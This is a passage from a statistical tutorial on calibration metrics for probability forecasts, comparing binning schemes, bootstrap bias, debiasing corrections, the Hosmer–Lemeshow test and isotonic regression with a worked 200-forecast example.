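The absolute area is the sum of each gap times the width of its bin, and equal-mass bins are widest where forecasts are rarest. With the edge at 0.2, the gaps are 0.01 and 0.03 in size and the widths are 0.2 and 0.8, so the area is 0.002 + 0.024 = 0.026. The upper bin holds half of the forecasts but contributes more than 90% of the area, compared with 75% of the ECE.

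The imbalance is also large with the four nearly equal-mass bins from earlier. The last bin, from 0.6 to 1, holds a quarter of the forecasts and has a gap of −0.07. It contributes two thirds of the total area (0.028 of 0.042) but only 39% of the ECE. The area calculation applies this gap to 40% of the scale, although the bin's forecasts of 0.65 were slightly too low.

The area also depends on where the edge lies between two forecast values. Moving the edge from 0.15 to 0.25 leaves the 200 forecasts in the same bins, so the ECE stays at 0.020, but the area falls from 0.027 to 0.025. Futami and Fujisawa place each edge at the highest forecast in the lower bin, which is 0.15 in this example. The choice matters more when a forecaster leaves long stretches of the scale unused.

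Equal-width bins avoid these problems, but their error bars can differ greatly in size. *Cumulative differences between subpopulations versus body mass index* (2024) reports that most of the literature prefers bins whose error bars are about the same size. Equal-mass bins only approximate this, because the standard error of a frequency depends on p(1 − p) as well as on the count. In the example, the standard error is 0.028 in the lower half of the forecasts and 0.042 in the upper half. To have equal error bars, a bin near 0.5 needs about five times as many forecasts as a bin near 0.05.

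### The rain forecasts for Niamey

Dimitriadis and colleagues show that a small shift in the bin edges can greatly change a diagram. They took 86 statistically corrected forecasts from the European system for rain in Niamey from July to September 2016 and drew the curve with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins. The three curves look very different. The ten-bin curve spikes sharply upward near 0.25, which they attribute to a bin with few forecasts.

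This happens mainly because the bin edges move. Going from ten bins to eleven narrows each bin only from 0.100 to 0.091, but it shifts every inner edge. The bin that contains 0.25 runs from 0.222 to 0.333 with nine bins, from 0.2 to 0.3 with ten and from 0.182 to 0.273 with eleven. Each bin holds fewer than ten forecasts on average, so moving a single rainy day across an edge can change a bin's frequency by more than 0.1. With so few forecasts, none of the three curves reliably shows the forecaster's calibration near 0.25.

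### A simulation in which the true error is known

Nobody knows the true curve for the Niamey data, so we cannot tell which of the three curves is closest to it. Roelofs and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating forecasters whose true curve they had chosen. They started with ten sets of outputs from image classifiers, covering four neural network designs and three collections of photographs. For each set they recorded the classifier's confidence in its top answer and whether that answer was right.

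They then fitted two smooth functions to each set, one for how often the classifier used each level of confidence and one for the calibration curve, which they constrained never to decrease. They calculated the true calibration error by integrating over these functions. They then drew 1,000 artificial data sets from the fitted functions and estimated the calibration error of each by binning. The average estimate minus the true error is the bias of that binning method. To check that the artificial data were realistic, they compared their binned errors with those of the original outputs and found them close.

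They tested three estimators in this way: the usual binned error with 15 bins, a version that subtracts an estimate of its own upward bias, and their own method, which chooses the number of bins from the data. All three were less biased with equal-mass bins than with equal-width bins. The advantage was clearest on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs on which the classifiers' confidence was mostly close to 1. It was smaller but still consistent on ImageNet, where confidence was more spread out.

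Roelofs and colleagues attribute the result to this crowding. Equal-width bins put most of the answers in the top bin and leave too few in each lower bin to estimate the frequencies well. The top bin can also hide detail. In the ImageNet data that Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues analysed, a third of the confidence scores were at least 0.97 and well calibrated. Ten equal-width bins would mix them with all the other scores above 0.9.

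This is good evidence for using equal-mass bins to measure the ECE of similar classifiers, but it doesn't extend to every forecaster. The network designs date from about 2016, and their confidence scores take many distinct values rather than a few round ones. The fitted curves were simple and never fell, so averaging within wide bins hid little detail. Roelofs and colleagues measured the root of the squared gaps, weighted by the number of answers, and did not test the absolute area, for which wide bins matter more.

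Theory does not settle the question either. For equal-width bins, Futami and Fujisawa's limit on the average error of the binned ECE is the one given earlier. For equal-mass bins it is

(1 + L)/B + (2 + L)(√(2B log 2/(n − B)) + 2B/(n − B)),

where L is again the steepness of the calibration curve. With 10,000 forecasts, 20 bins and L = 1, the limits are 0.15 for equal-width bins and 0.27 for equal-mass bins. The second is larger partly because the edges themselves depend on the sample. But these are upper limits that hold for any distribution of forecasts, and the typical error can be far below them, so they don't contradict the simulation.

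The evidence on rankings is mixed too. Roelofs and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Nixon and colleagues in which equal-mass bins gave more consistent rankings of correction methods. Pavlovic cites a 2020 study by Ashukha and colleagues, which found that binned calibration measures gave inconsistent rankings of models because they were sensitive to the choice of bins.

### Rounded forecasts and ties

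Rounding often produces tied forecasts, which make equal-mass bins harder to form as the number of bins grows. In the running example, ten equal-mass bins should hold 20 forecasts each, but 60 forecasts are tied at 0.05 and 40 at 0.15.

One solution is to keep tied forecasts together. Futami and Fujisawa's rule for the edges then gives seven bins instead of ten, because several edges coincide. The bins hold 60, 40, 20, 20, 20, 20 and 20 forecasts, and the ECE is 0.060.

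The other is to split the ties. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) sorts the forecasts and cuts the list into groups whose sizes differ by at most one. In the example, this divides the 60 forecasts of 0.05 into three groups of 20, each with one expected event. If the six events are spread evenly, the ECE is still 0.060. But if someone has sorted the spreadsheet by forecast and then by outcome, all six events fall in one group, and all four events at 0.15 fall in one of that value's two groups. The ECE is then 0.090, although only the order of the rows has changed.

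Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues put tied forecasts in random order, which prevents the second kind of sorting but can give a different answer each time. Keeping tied forecasts in the same bin is safer because the bins' contents then don't depend on the order of the file, although the bins hold unequal numbers of forecasts.

Dai and Wang compared the two kinds of bin on the stated confidence of language models, which consists largely of ties. They used ten bins and 1,000 questions from MMLU. In two of the conditions, the models gave their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 20:

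| Model and scale | ECE, equal-width | ECE, equal-mass | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, 0–100 | 0.082 | 0.051 | 0.031 |
| GPT-5.2, 0–20 | 0.054 | 0.048 | 0.006 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick, 0–100 | 0.115 | 0.078 | 0.037 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick, 0–20 | 0.082 | 0.075 | 0.007 |

The two columns in each row use the same answers and stated confidence. They would agree if every group of answers had been overconfident, so the equal-width bins must have separated some underconfident answers that the equal-mass bins merged with overconfident ones. The lower number is therefore not necessarily more accurate.

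The kind of bin also changes how much the 0–20 scale appears to improve calibration. Switching GPT-5.2 to this scale lowers its ECE by 0.028 with equal-width bins, but by only 0.003 with equal-mass bins. For LLaMA-4-Maverick, the reduction shrinks from 0.033 to 0.003. On this evidence, the scale's effect on calibration could be very small. Dai and Wang's main argument for the scale is based on a different measure, how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which does not use these bins.

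### Folding the scale at one half

Some analysts combine the two halves of the probability scale before binning, which is called folding. If a forecast probability p is below 0.5, they replace it with 1 − p and replace the outcome y with 1 − y, so a 20% forecast of rain becomes an 80% forecast of dry weather. Folding happens automatically when a program measures confidence in the more likely of two outcomes.

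Folding turns the ten values in the example into five. For example, the 60 forecasts of 0.05 join the 20 forecasts of 0.95. Of the 60 events given a 5% chance, 54 did not happen, and 17 of the 20 events given a 95% chance did happen, so 71 of the 80 folded forecasts were right.

| Folded forecast | Forecasts | Expected right | Right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 20 | 11 | 9 | −2 |
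| 0.65 | 20 | 13 | 14 | +1 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 22.5 | 19 | −3.5 |
| 0.85 | 50 | 42.5 | 44 | +1.5 |
| 0.95 | 80 | 76 | 71 | −5 |

The absolute differences add up to 13, so the ECE is 13/200, or 0.065. Five unfolded equal-width bins give 0.035, even though folding also produces five groups. The unfolded bins pool neighbours, such as 0.05 and 0.15, whose errors have opposite signs in this data set, so they partly cancel. Folding pools 0.05 with 0.95. An overconfident forecaster is too low at 0.05 and too high at 0.95, but reversing the outcomes for forecasts below 0.5 gives both errors the same sign, so they add up.

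Folding is therefore useful for detecting overconfidence and underconfidence. Overall, the folded forecasts have a mean confidence of 0.825, and 78.5% of them were right. But folding hides a general bias towards predicting the event, as with the forecaster whose 20% and 80% chances of rain were both 10 percentage points too high. It is unsuitable when the direction of the error matters, as it does for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

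The folded scale runs only from 0.5 to 1, which also affects the absolute area. Adding the five gaps and multiplying by the bin width of 0.1 gives an area of 0.036, which looks much better than the original 0.080. Dividing that area by the scale's length of 0.5 gives an average distance of 0.072, which is the figure to compare with 0.080. Forecasts of exactly 0.5 also need a rule, because either outcome could count as the predicted one.

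### Fixing the bins in advance

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues consider the analyst's freedom to choose bins especially troublesome where regulators want one standard for everyone. The simplest protection is to write down the method before seeing any outcomes. The written method should state the number and kind of bins, which bin a forecast on an edge belongs to, how to handle ties and empty bins, and whether the scale is folded. This prevents an analyst from picking a convenient result, though the bins may still be badly placed.

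An analyst using equal-mass bins can choose the rule for finding the edges before the forecasts exist, but not the edges themselves. *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* (2021) discusses two options for the related task of correcting forecasts with bins. An analyst can set the edges on part of the data and measure the frequencies on the rest, or use all the data for both steps. When measuring calibration, taking the edges from an earlier batch of forecasts lets the analyst use the same bins for later batches.

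Published results can still be checked by recalculating them with other bins. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) does this for a model's original confidence scores and two corrected versions, using 5, 10, 15 and 20 equal-width bins and 10 equal-mass bins. The ECE of the original scores varied from 0.133 to 0.156, but it was the highest of the three every time, and the same correction always had the lowest. That correction's lead over the other was less stable, at 0.035 with 10 equal-width bins and 0.014 with 10 equal-mass bins.

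*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) avoids choosing an edge by splitting the forecasts into two bins at every possible point between 0 and 1 and averaging the resulting ECEs. For the 200 forecasts, this average is 0.027. Averaging also removes the sudden jumps that occur when forecasts cross an edge. Suppose half the forecasts are 0.49 and the event always happens, while the other half are 0.51 and it never happens. With an edge at 0.5, the ECE is 0.51. If every forecast rises by 0.02, they all fall in the same bin and the ECE drops to 0.02. The average over all splits changes only slightly.

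Hartline and colleagues recommend a version that squares the difference between events and expected events in each bin, adds the two squares, divides by n² and averages over the splits. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, its expected value is the sum of p(1 − p) over all forecasts, divided by n². For the 200 forecasts, the expected value is 0.00063 and the observed value is 0.00047, so this measure gives no sign of miscalibration.

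Fixing the bins in advance does not help if someone then adjusts the forecasts to suit them. *h-calibration* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes this as overfitting to a binning scheme, and points out that zero error with one set of bins does not guarantee a small error with another. In the example, raising the 100 lowest forecasts by 0.01 and lowering the others by 0.03 reduces the ECE with two equal-mass bins from 0.020 to exactly 0. With ten equal-width bins, the same adjustment reduces it only from 0.070 to 0.066.

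## Telling miscalibration from chance

With ten bins, the 200 forecasts have a binned ECE of 0.070, while a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave the same forecasts would average 0.062. The difference could be due to chance, because a calibrated forecaster's ECE varies from one set of outcomes to the next. A simulation shows how much it varies.

### The simulation check

1. Keep the forecasts and the bins as they are.
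2. For each forecast p, draw a new outcome that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.
3. Compute the calibration measure from the forecasts and the new outcomes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Find the share of simulated values that are at least as large as the observed one.

The simulated outcomes follow what Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues call perfect calibration, meaning that the events are independent and each happens with exactly its forecast probability. The share in the last step is a p-value, so a small share means that chance rarely produces such a large value. With 10,000 repetitions, the simulation adds an error of at most about 0.01 to the p-value.

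For the 200 forecasts, the simulated ECEs have a mean of 0.062 and a standard deviation of 0.015. About a third reach the observed 0.070, so the ECE gives no real evidence of miscalibration. About one simulated data set in twenty has an ECE of 0.090 or more. The simulated absolute areas have a mean of 0.089 and a standard deviation of 0.022, and well over half exceed the observed 0.080.

The same check works for the maximum gap, the ICI or any other measure, as long as the analyst repeats every step that depends on the outcomes. For example, the method of Roelofs and colleagues uses the event frequencies to choose the number of bins, so the analyst has to choose that number again for each simulated data set.

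The p-value depends on the measure. The ECE responds to deviations of any shape, which makes it a weak test for any one shape. Folding the scale at 0.5 gives a more direct test of overconfidence. Under perfect calibration, the folded forecasts imply 165 correct predictions with a standard deviation of 5.0, but 157 were correct. A shortfall of 8 or more happens by chance about 7% of the time. This is a stronger hint of overconfidence than the ECE gives, but the 7% is valid only if the analyst decided to test for overconfidence before seeing the outcomes.

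### Bars around the diagonal and bars around the curve

The simulated outcomes can also go on the reliability diagram. In each bin, the middle 95% of the simulated event frequencies form a bar around the diagonal. These are the consistency bars that Bröcker and Smith recommend. A confidence bar instead surrounds the observed frequency and shows which true frequencies are compatible with it. Four bins of the example show the difference:

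| Forecast | Events | Observed frequency | 95% consistency bar | 95% confidence bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6 of 60 | 0.10 | 0.00–0.12 | 0.04–0.21 |
| 0.25 | 7 of 20 | 0.35 | 0.10–0.45 | 0.15–0.59 |
| 0.75 | 6 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.50–1.00 | 0.26–0.88 |
| 0.95 | 17 of 20 | 0.85 | 0.85–1.00 | 0.62–0.97 |

Consistency bars show whether a point's distance from the diagonal could be due to chance. All ten points in the example lie inside their bars, although the last is on the edge. Confidence bars show how large the miscalibration could be. When this forecaster gives a probability of 0.75, the true frequency could be as low as 0.26 or as high as 0.88.

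Dimitriadis and colleagues extend both kinds of bar to bands along a whole curve. They simulate outcomes from the original forecasts to get a consistency band, and from the probabilities on the estimated curve to get a confidence band. In 1,000 simulated data sets per setting, their 90% bands generally had accurate coverage or were slightly too wide.

These bars and bands apply to one point at a time. If ten independent bars each had exactly a 5% chance of missing their point, a calibrated forecaster would have at least one point outside its bar with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In the example the probability is about 19%, because event counts are whole numbers, so the bars have to be wider than an exact 5% chance would require. One point just outside its bar is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration. The simulation check avoids this problem because it tests a single overall measure.

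### Why the bootstrap pushes an absolute measure upwards

Many papers report a bootstrap interval for the ECE or ICI. The ordinary bootstrap draws 200 forecast–outcome pairs from the 200 observed ones, with replacement, and recomputes the measure each time. This treats the observed curve as the true one, but the observed gaps between curve and diagonal already include chance variation, and resampling adds more.

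Five of the ten events forecast at 0.45 happened, a gap of 0.05. If each resample also has ten forecasts in this bin, usually 3 to 7 of the events happen, and the absolute gap averages about 0.135. Across all ten bins, the bootstrap ECEs average about 0.09, well above the observed 0.070. A 95% interval runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.14, which excludes zero even though the data are compatible with perfect calibration.

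Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call this effect folding. The estimated gap varies around its true value, and taking the absolute value folds the negative part of the estimate's distribution onto the positive side. They also note that a bootstrap interval for the ICI never contains 0, even for a calibrated model, because an average of absolute errors is always positive. The interval of 0.008 to 0.023 that Austin and Steyerberg give for the ICI of their spline regression is therefore not evidence that the model is miscalibrated.

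The squared measure has a similar problem. In *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error*, Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024) found that bootstrap intervals miss the true value too often in finite samples, especially when the calibration error is small. Their own interval uses an estimate corrected for upward bias, and it includes 0 whenever that estimate is small enough to be due to chance.

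### Removing the bias from squared gaps

For squared gaps, the bias has a simple formula. Suppose that a bin holds n forecasts, all equal to p, and that the events really happen with probability c. The observed frequency ȳ has mean c and variance c(1 − c)/n, so

E[(ȳ − p)²] = (c − p)² + c(1 − c)/n.

The first term is the true squared gap and the second is what chance adds. The second term contains the unknown c, but the data provide an unbiased estimate of it. Since E[ȳ²] = c² + c(1 − c)/n,

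E[ȳ(1 − ȳ)] = c − c² − c(1 − c)/n = c(1 − c)(n − 1)/n.

Dividing by n − 1 gives c(1 − c)/n, exactly the amount to remove. The debiased estimate of the squared gap is therefore

(ȳ − p)² − ȳ(1 − ȳ)/(n − 1),

and weighting each bin by its share of the forecasts gives the overall estimate. Two works from meteorology introduced this kind of correction: Bröcker (2012), in *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, and Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*.

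We can get the same estimate by multiplying the errors y − p for every pair of separate forecasts in the bin and averaging the products. If the events are independent, the product of the chance parts of two errors is zero on average, so only the shared error c − p contributes to the average. This version also works when the forecast probabilities in a bin differ. Both versions need at least two forecasts, since a single forecast gives no pairs and makes the formula divide by zero.

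In the first bin of the example, the squared gap is 0.0025 and the correction is 0.10 × 0.90/59, or 0.0015, which leaves 0.0010. In the bin at 0.55, the correction of 0.0267 is larger than the squared gap of 0.0225. Over all ten bins, the weighted squared gaps add up to 0.0060 and the corrections to 0.0101. The estimate is the difference, −0.0041, which gives no evidence of miscalibration.

A squared distance cannot be negative, but its estimate must sometimes be negative to average zero for a calibrated forecaster. Replacing negative estimates with 0 would bring back part of the upward bias, which matters when someone averages results from many small data sets. It is therefore better to keep negative estimates and interpret them as no evidence of miscalibration.

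The correction reduces precision only slightly. In *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, Siegert (2013) simulated 250 forecasts a hundred times, with a true squared error of 0.034. The average estimate was 0.0032 too high without the correction and 0.0012 too low with it, and the second error is within the range expected from only a hundred runs. The correction raised the variance by less than 1%. Siegert also applied it to ten years of daily forecasts of whether the temperature in Dresden would be more than 5°C above the seasonal norm. The estimated squared error fell from 0.00091 to 0.00041, so by this estimate chance accounted for more than half of the apparent miscalibration.

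The correction helps more when there are more bins. Kumar and colleagues prove that, without it, the number of forecasts sufficient to estimate the squared error within 50% grows roughly in proportion to the number of bins, but with it, only roughly in proportion to the square root of that number. This is because the uncorrected biases are all positive and add up, while the errors that remain after correction partly cancel across bins.

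### Why absolute gaps are harder to correct

Chance adds c(1 − c)/n to the expected squared gap, whatever the forecast is, but the amount it adds to the expected absolute gap depends on the true gap, which is unknown.

A formula can correct this bias only approximately. The expected value of any estimate computed from n outcomes is a polynomial in c, because the probability of each possible number of events is a polynomial in c. The true absolute gap |c − p| is not a polynomial, because it has a sharp corner at c = p.

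Kumar and colleagues simulate new frequencies around the observed ones, measure how much the ECE rises on average, and subtract that rise from the original ECE. For the 200 forecasts, the rise is about 0.022, which gives a corrected ECE of 0.048. The correction is usually too small when the forecasts are well calibrated, because the method treats the observed gaps as the true ones, and chance adds less to a large gap than to a small one.

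Sadatsafavi and colleagues use a "global inversion" that shrinks all the gaps by the same factor, chosen so that the shrunken gaps plus chance would produce the observed average. In the example, the factor is about 0.33 and the corrected ECE is 0.023. Two reasonable corrections differ by a factor of two on the same data, so neither result deserves much trust with so few forecasts.

In the simulations, global inversion removed the most bias overall. For perfectly calibrated models and curves fitted by local regression, it reduced the average ICI from 0.0245 to 0.0083. For miscalibrated models, the bias also fell, but the typical error of a single estimate hardly changed (from 0.0127 to 0.0124), so the correction is most useful when the forecasts are nearly calibrated.

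They also show how sample size can distort a comparison. They fitted a model of 30-day mortality to 8,830 heart-attack patients and tested it on samples of other patients. The same model had an average ICI of 0.0130 with 500 test patients and 0.0044 with 32,000. Chance alone would give 0.0120 with 500 patients. Global inversion reduced the two averages to 0.0067 and 0.0039. Sample size can distort a comparison of ethnic groups in the same way, because a model that is equally well calibrated for every group will tend to look worse for the smaller ones.

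### How many forecasts it takes

Roelofs and colleagues measured how often a test based on calibration error misses real miscalibration. They simulated forecasts spread evenly from 0 to 1, with true curves of the form c(p) = pᵈ, and varied d to change the size of the error. They set the test's threshold so that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would fail 5% of the time. Detecting a root-mean-square error of 2 percentage points took more than 10,000 forecasts. With fewer than 500, the test reliably detected only errors above 10 points.

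These limits apply to the usual ECE with equal-width bins and to their own method, which missed less, particularly below 10,000 forecasts. They don't apply to every possible test. The curves pᵈ lie entirely on one side of the diagonal, so comparing the total number of events with the sum of the forecasts would detect them more easily. With evenly spread forecasts, this comparison has a four-in-five chance of detecting an average error of about 1.1 points with 10,000 forecasts, or about 5 points with 500. But it misses overconfidence altogether if the errors on the two sides of 0.5 cancel.

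In either case, detecting an error half as large takes about four times as many forecasts. With 200 forecasts, a test that finds no miscalibration doesn't rule out errors large enough to matter to many users.

### The Hosmer–Lemeshow test

Medical researchers have long tested calibration with the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. It sorts the forecasts into groups and compares the observed number of events O with the expected number E in each, and does the same for the non-events. For a group of n forecasts, the two parts combine into one term:

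(O − E)²/E + (O − E)²/(n − E) = (O − E)² / (n p̄(1 − p̄)),

where p̄ is the mean forecast. Each term is the squared difference divided by roughly the variance expected from chance, and the test statistic is their sum. Sun and colleagues show that replacing the denominators E and n − E with n, and dividing the sum by the total number of forecasts, gives the usual estimate of the squared calibration error. Compared with that estimate, the test gives more weight to gaps near 0 and 1, where chance variation is small.

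If a logistic regression model is correct and is tested on the data used to fit it, the statistic for m groups approximately follows a chi-square distribution with m − 2 degrees of freedom. For forecasts made before the outcomes were known, the appropriate number of degrees of freedom is m, because the forecasts were not fitted to those outcomes.

The result depends heavily on the grouping, as the 200 forecasts show:

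| Groups | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the ten forecast values | 11.8 | 0.30 |
| Five equal-width bins | 3.7 | 0.60 |
| Two equal-width bins | 2.9 | 0.23 |
| 0.05; 0.15 to 0.85; 0.95 | 7.7 | 0.05 |

The three groups in the last row keep the two most suspicious values apart and pool everything else. An analyst who chose these groups after looking at the data could report a borderline significant result, while another analyst reported a p-value of 0.60 for the same forecasts. With ten groups, the forecasts of 0.95 contribute 4.2 of the statistic's total of 11.8, and one more event among them would reduce the total to 8.7. The chi-square approximation is also poor for that group, which has only one expected non-event. Using the Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic in the simulation check avoids the approximation, but the result still depends on the grouping.

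A high p-value does not establish calibration. The mildly overconfident curve c(p) = 0.05 + 0.9p has a true ECE of 0.033 for these forecasts. If the expected frequencies are taken from this curve, the ten-group statistic is 5.3, so the curve fits the data better than perfect calibration does. With enough forecasts, even a small miscalibration produces a low p-value. If the same frequencies, and therefore the same gaps, came from 20,000 forecasts instead of 200, the statistic would be a hundred times larger and the p-value practically zero.

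### Comparing two forecasters on the same events

When two forecasters predict the same events, the bootstrap should resample events, keeping each outcome together with both forecasts. For each resample, the analyst computes each forecaster's calibration measure and subtracts one from the other. The spread of these differences shows how much the comparison depends on which events happened to be in the data.

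Suppose a second forecaster says 0.10 wherever the first says 0.05 and otherwise agrees. Six of those 60 events happened, so the second forecaster's gap there is zero. With one bin per forecast value, the second forecaster's ECE is 0.055, compared with 0.070 for the first.

To keep the arithmetic simple, let every resample contain 60 events from this group. The other 140 events add the same amount to both ECEs and cancel in the difference. Only the number of events X among the 60 matters. The first forecaster is off by |X − 3| events and the second by |X − 6|:

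| Events among the 60 | Share of resamples | First ECE minus second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 14% | −0.015 |
| 4 | 13% | −0.005 |
| 5 | 17% | +0.005 |
| 6 or more | 56% | +0.015 |

The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.015 to +0.015, and the first forecaster scores better in 27% of the resamples. The data therefore don't establish that the second is better calibrated. Resampling each forecaster's data separately would raise the standard deviation of the difference from 0.011 to about 0.029, because the chance variation in the other 140 events would no longer cancel.

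For the same reason, overlapping intervals for two forecasters don't show that the difference is due to chance. In Austin and Steyerberg's heart-attack study, the 95% intervals for the ICI overlapped, at 0.008 to 0.023 for spline regression and 0.020 to 0.036 for random forests, but the interval for the difference excluded zero. Austin and Steyerberg resampled the training patients and refitted the models each time, so their intervals describe the modeling methods rather than particular fitted models. An analyst comparing two finished models should resample only the test cases.

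Pairing does not remove the upward bias in absolute measures. This bias affects both forecasters, but unequally if their noise floors differ. In that case, comparing the debiased squared estimates is safer.

### Related events need resampling in clusters

All these methods, in the forms given so far, assume that the events are independent. Rain on neighbouring days, deaths in one hospital and several forecasts of one election are not. If one event in such a cluster happens, the others become more likely, so the event frequency varies more than the formula for independent events implies. For clusters of m events in the same bin, with correlation ρ between any two of them, the variance is larger by the factor

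1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Suppose the 200 forecasts covered only 40 events, each forecast five times with the same probability. Then ρ is 1 and the factor is 5. The noise floor with ten bins is multiplied by √5, from 0.062 to about 0.14, and an ECE of 0.070 would be unusually low for a calibrated forecaster.

Pinson, McSharry and Madsen (2010), in *Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables*, use simulations to show that, for wind power, correlation between successive hours adds to the deviations from the diagonal, so consistency bars that assume independence have poor coverage. Bars from simulated series with realistic correlation did significantly better. Their diagrams are for predicted distributions, not event probabilities. They accept that independence may be a reasonable assumption for event forecasts if those in the same bin are scattered sparsely and randomly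 over time, which would not be true of a bin full of forecasts from one rainy week.

When events are correlated, the bootstrap should draw whole clusters with replacement, such as all the forecasts about one election, all the patients of one hospital or all the days of one week, so that the resamples keep the correlation within each cluster. If two forecasters are being compared, each cluster drawn should include both sets of forecasts. The clusters should be large enough that events in different clusters are nearly independent, but the interval is unreliable if there are only a handful of clusters.

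The simulation check is harder to adapt, because the forecasts give the probability of each event but not how strongly the events are related. When someone forecasts the same event repeatedly, as with daily updates before an election, the simplest solution is to keep one forecast per event, made at a fixed time before the outcome. Forecasts made at other times can be checked separately.

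## Estimating the curve without hand-picked bins

The binned ECE of the 200 forecasts ranges from 0.010 to 0.070, depending on the number of equal-width bins. Statisticians have proposed several methods that don't require the analyst to choose the bins. Some derive the bins from the data or replace them with a smooth curve, and others compute a number directly from the sorted forecasts. All of them require some assumption about the true curve, and most still leave the analyst with some choice to make.

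### Isotonic regression and the CORP diagram

Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the forecast rises. The usual algorithm has the name pool-adjacent-violators:

1. Sort the forecasts and give each distinct value its own group.
2. Compute the event frequency in each group.
3. Wherever a group has a lower frequency than the group on its left, merge the two and compute the frequency of the merged group.
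4. Repeat until no frequency is lower than the one before it.

Each forecast's fitted probability is then the event frequency in its final group. For example, if six different forecasts, in ascending order, have the outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, the algorithm merges the third and fourth, and the fitted probabilities are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

Dimitriadis and colleagues plot these fitted probabilities against the forecasts and join them with straight lines to make a CORP diagram. The name stands for "consistent", "optimally binned", "reproducible" and "PAV", the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. Each flat stretch of the curve is in effect a bin, but the data determine where it begins and ends.

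In the 200 forecasts, the event frequency falls three times, so there are three merges:

| Forecast | Event frequency | Fitted probability | Distance from diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.333 | 0.017 |
| 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.450 | 0.000 |
| 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.450 | 0.100 |
| 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.650 | 0.000 |
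| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.650 | 0.100 |
| 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.050 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.850 | 0.100 |

Merging reduces the average distance between the curve and the diagonal over the 200 forecasts from 0.070 to 0.057. Weighting by bin width instead, merging reduces the absolute area from 0.080 to 0.055.

Merging two groups can never increase the average distance between the curve and the diagonal over the forecasts. Merging happens only when the left group has the higher event frequency, and the diagonal is lower on the left, so the left gap (frequency minus forecast) is always greater than the right gap. Merging moves the two gaps towards each other without changing the total number of events, so the sum of the absolute gaps over the forecasts cannot increase. For example, at forecasts of 0.25 and 0.35, the gaps go from +0.10 and −0.05 to +0.083 and −0.017.

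By the same argument, merging lowers the average distance that chance alone produces for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. With these ten values, that distance is 0.062 before merging, and it is still above zero afterwards. The 0.057 therefore doesn't mean the forecasts were off by 5.7 percentage points on average. The simulation check from the previous section still works if the analyst repeats the merging for every simulated data set.

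Isotonic regression has no settings. Dimitriadis and colleagues note that the same curve has the smallest squared error and the highest likelihood of all curves that never fall, so the analyst doesn't have to choose between the two criteria. For the Niamey rain forecasts, whose diagram changed so much between 9, 10 and 11 bins, the method gives a single curve without the spike near 0.25. For the uncorrected forecasts from the same European system, it assigns a probability of 0.125 to all forecasts from 9/52 to 20/52 and 0.481 to all forecasts from 21/52 to 42/52. With 86 forecasts, the data probably can't support much more detail than these two long steps.

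### Does the event frequency never fall?

Isotonic regression assumes that the event probability never falls as the forecast rises. Dimitriadis and colleagues consider this assumption natural because practitioners routinely dismiss a falling curve as an artefact.

Roelofs and colleagues give a theoretical reason for models trained by maximum likelihood, which includes most neural network classifiers. It uses the ROC curve, which shows how well forecasts separate events from non-events. As an alarm threshold moves down from 1 to 0, the curve plots the share of events above the threshold against the share of non-events above it. If b is the overall event frequency, the slope of the ROC curve at threshold p is

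(c(p) / (1 − c(p))) · ((1 − b) / b),

which rises and falls with c(p). With unlimited data, a model that maximizes the likelihood has an ROC curve that only gets flatter as the threshold moves down. The slope is therefore highest for the highest forecasts, and c(p) never falls as p rises.

This argument is good for a model tested on the kind of data it was trained on, but it doesn't cover human forecasters or a model moved to a new hospital or climate. Suppose that events forecast at 0.45 happen 55% of the time, events forecast at 0.55 happen 45% of the time, and the forecaster uses both values equally often. Isotonic regression merges the two groups and fits 0.50 to both, so the estimated average error is 0.05 when the true one is 0.10, and more data doesn't correct this.

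If the true curve never decreases, the curve fitted by isotonic regression approaches it as the number of forecasts, n, grows. The mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n when the forecasts take only a few distinct values, and in proportion to n^(−2/3) when they can take any value and the true curve is smooth and rises everywhere. Equal-mass bins also achieve the n^(−2/3) rate if their number grows with the cube root of n, so isotonic regression has no advantage in the long run over binning with a well-chosen number of bins.

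Isotonic regression has an advantage in smaller samples. Dimitriadis and colleagues simulated forecasts with three different distributions and compared isotonic regression with 5, 10 or 50 fixed bins and with three rules for increasing the number of equal-mass bins. Isotonic regression had the smallest squared error at every sample size. But the simulated forecasts were all perfectly calibrated, so the true curve always rose, which is the case that suits isotonic regression best.

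### The monotonic sweep

The monotonic sweep of Roelofs and colleagues uses the same assumption to choose the number of bins. It starts with two equal-mass bins and adds one at a time until the event frequency falls between any two adjacent bins. It then returns the binned ECE for the previous number of bins.

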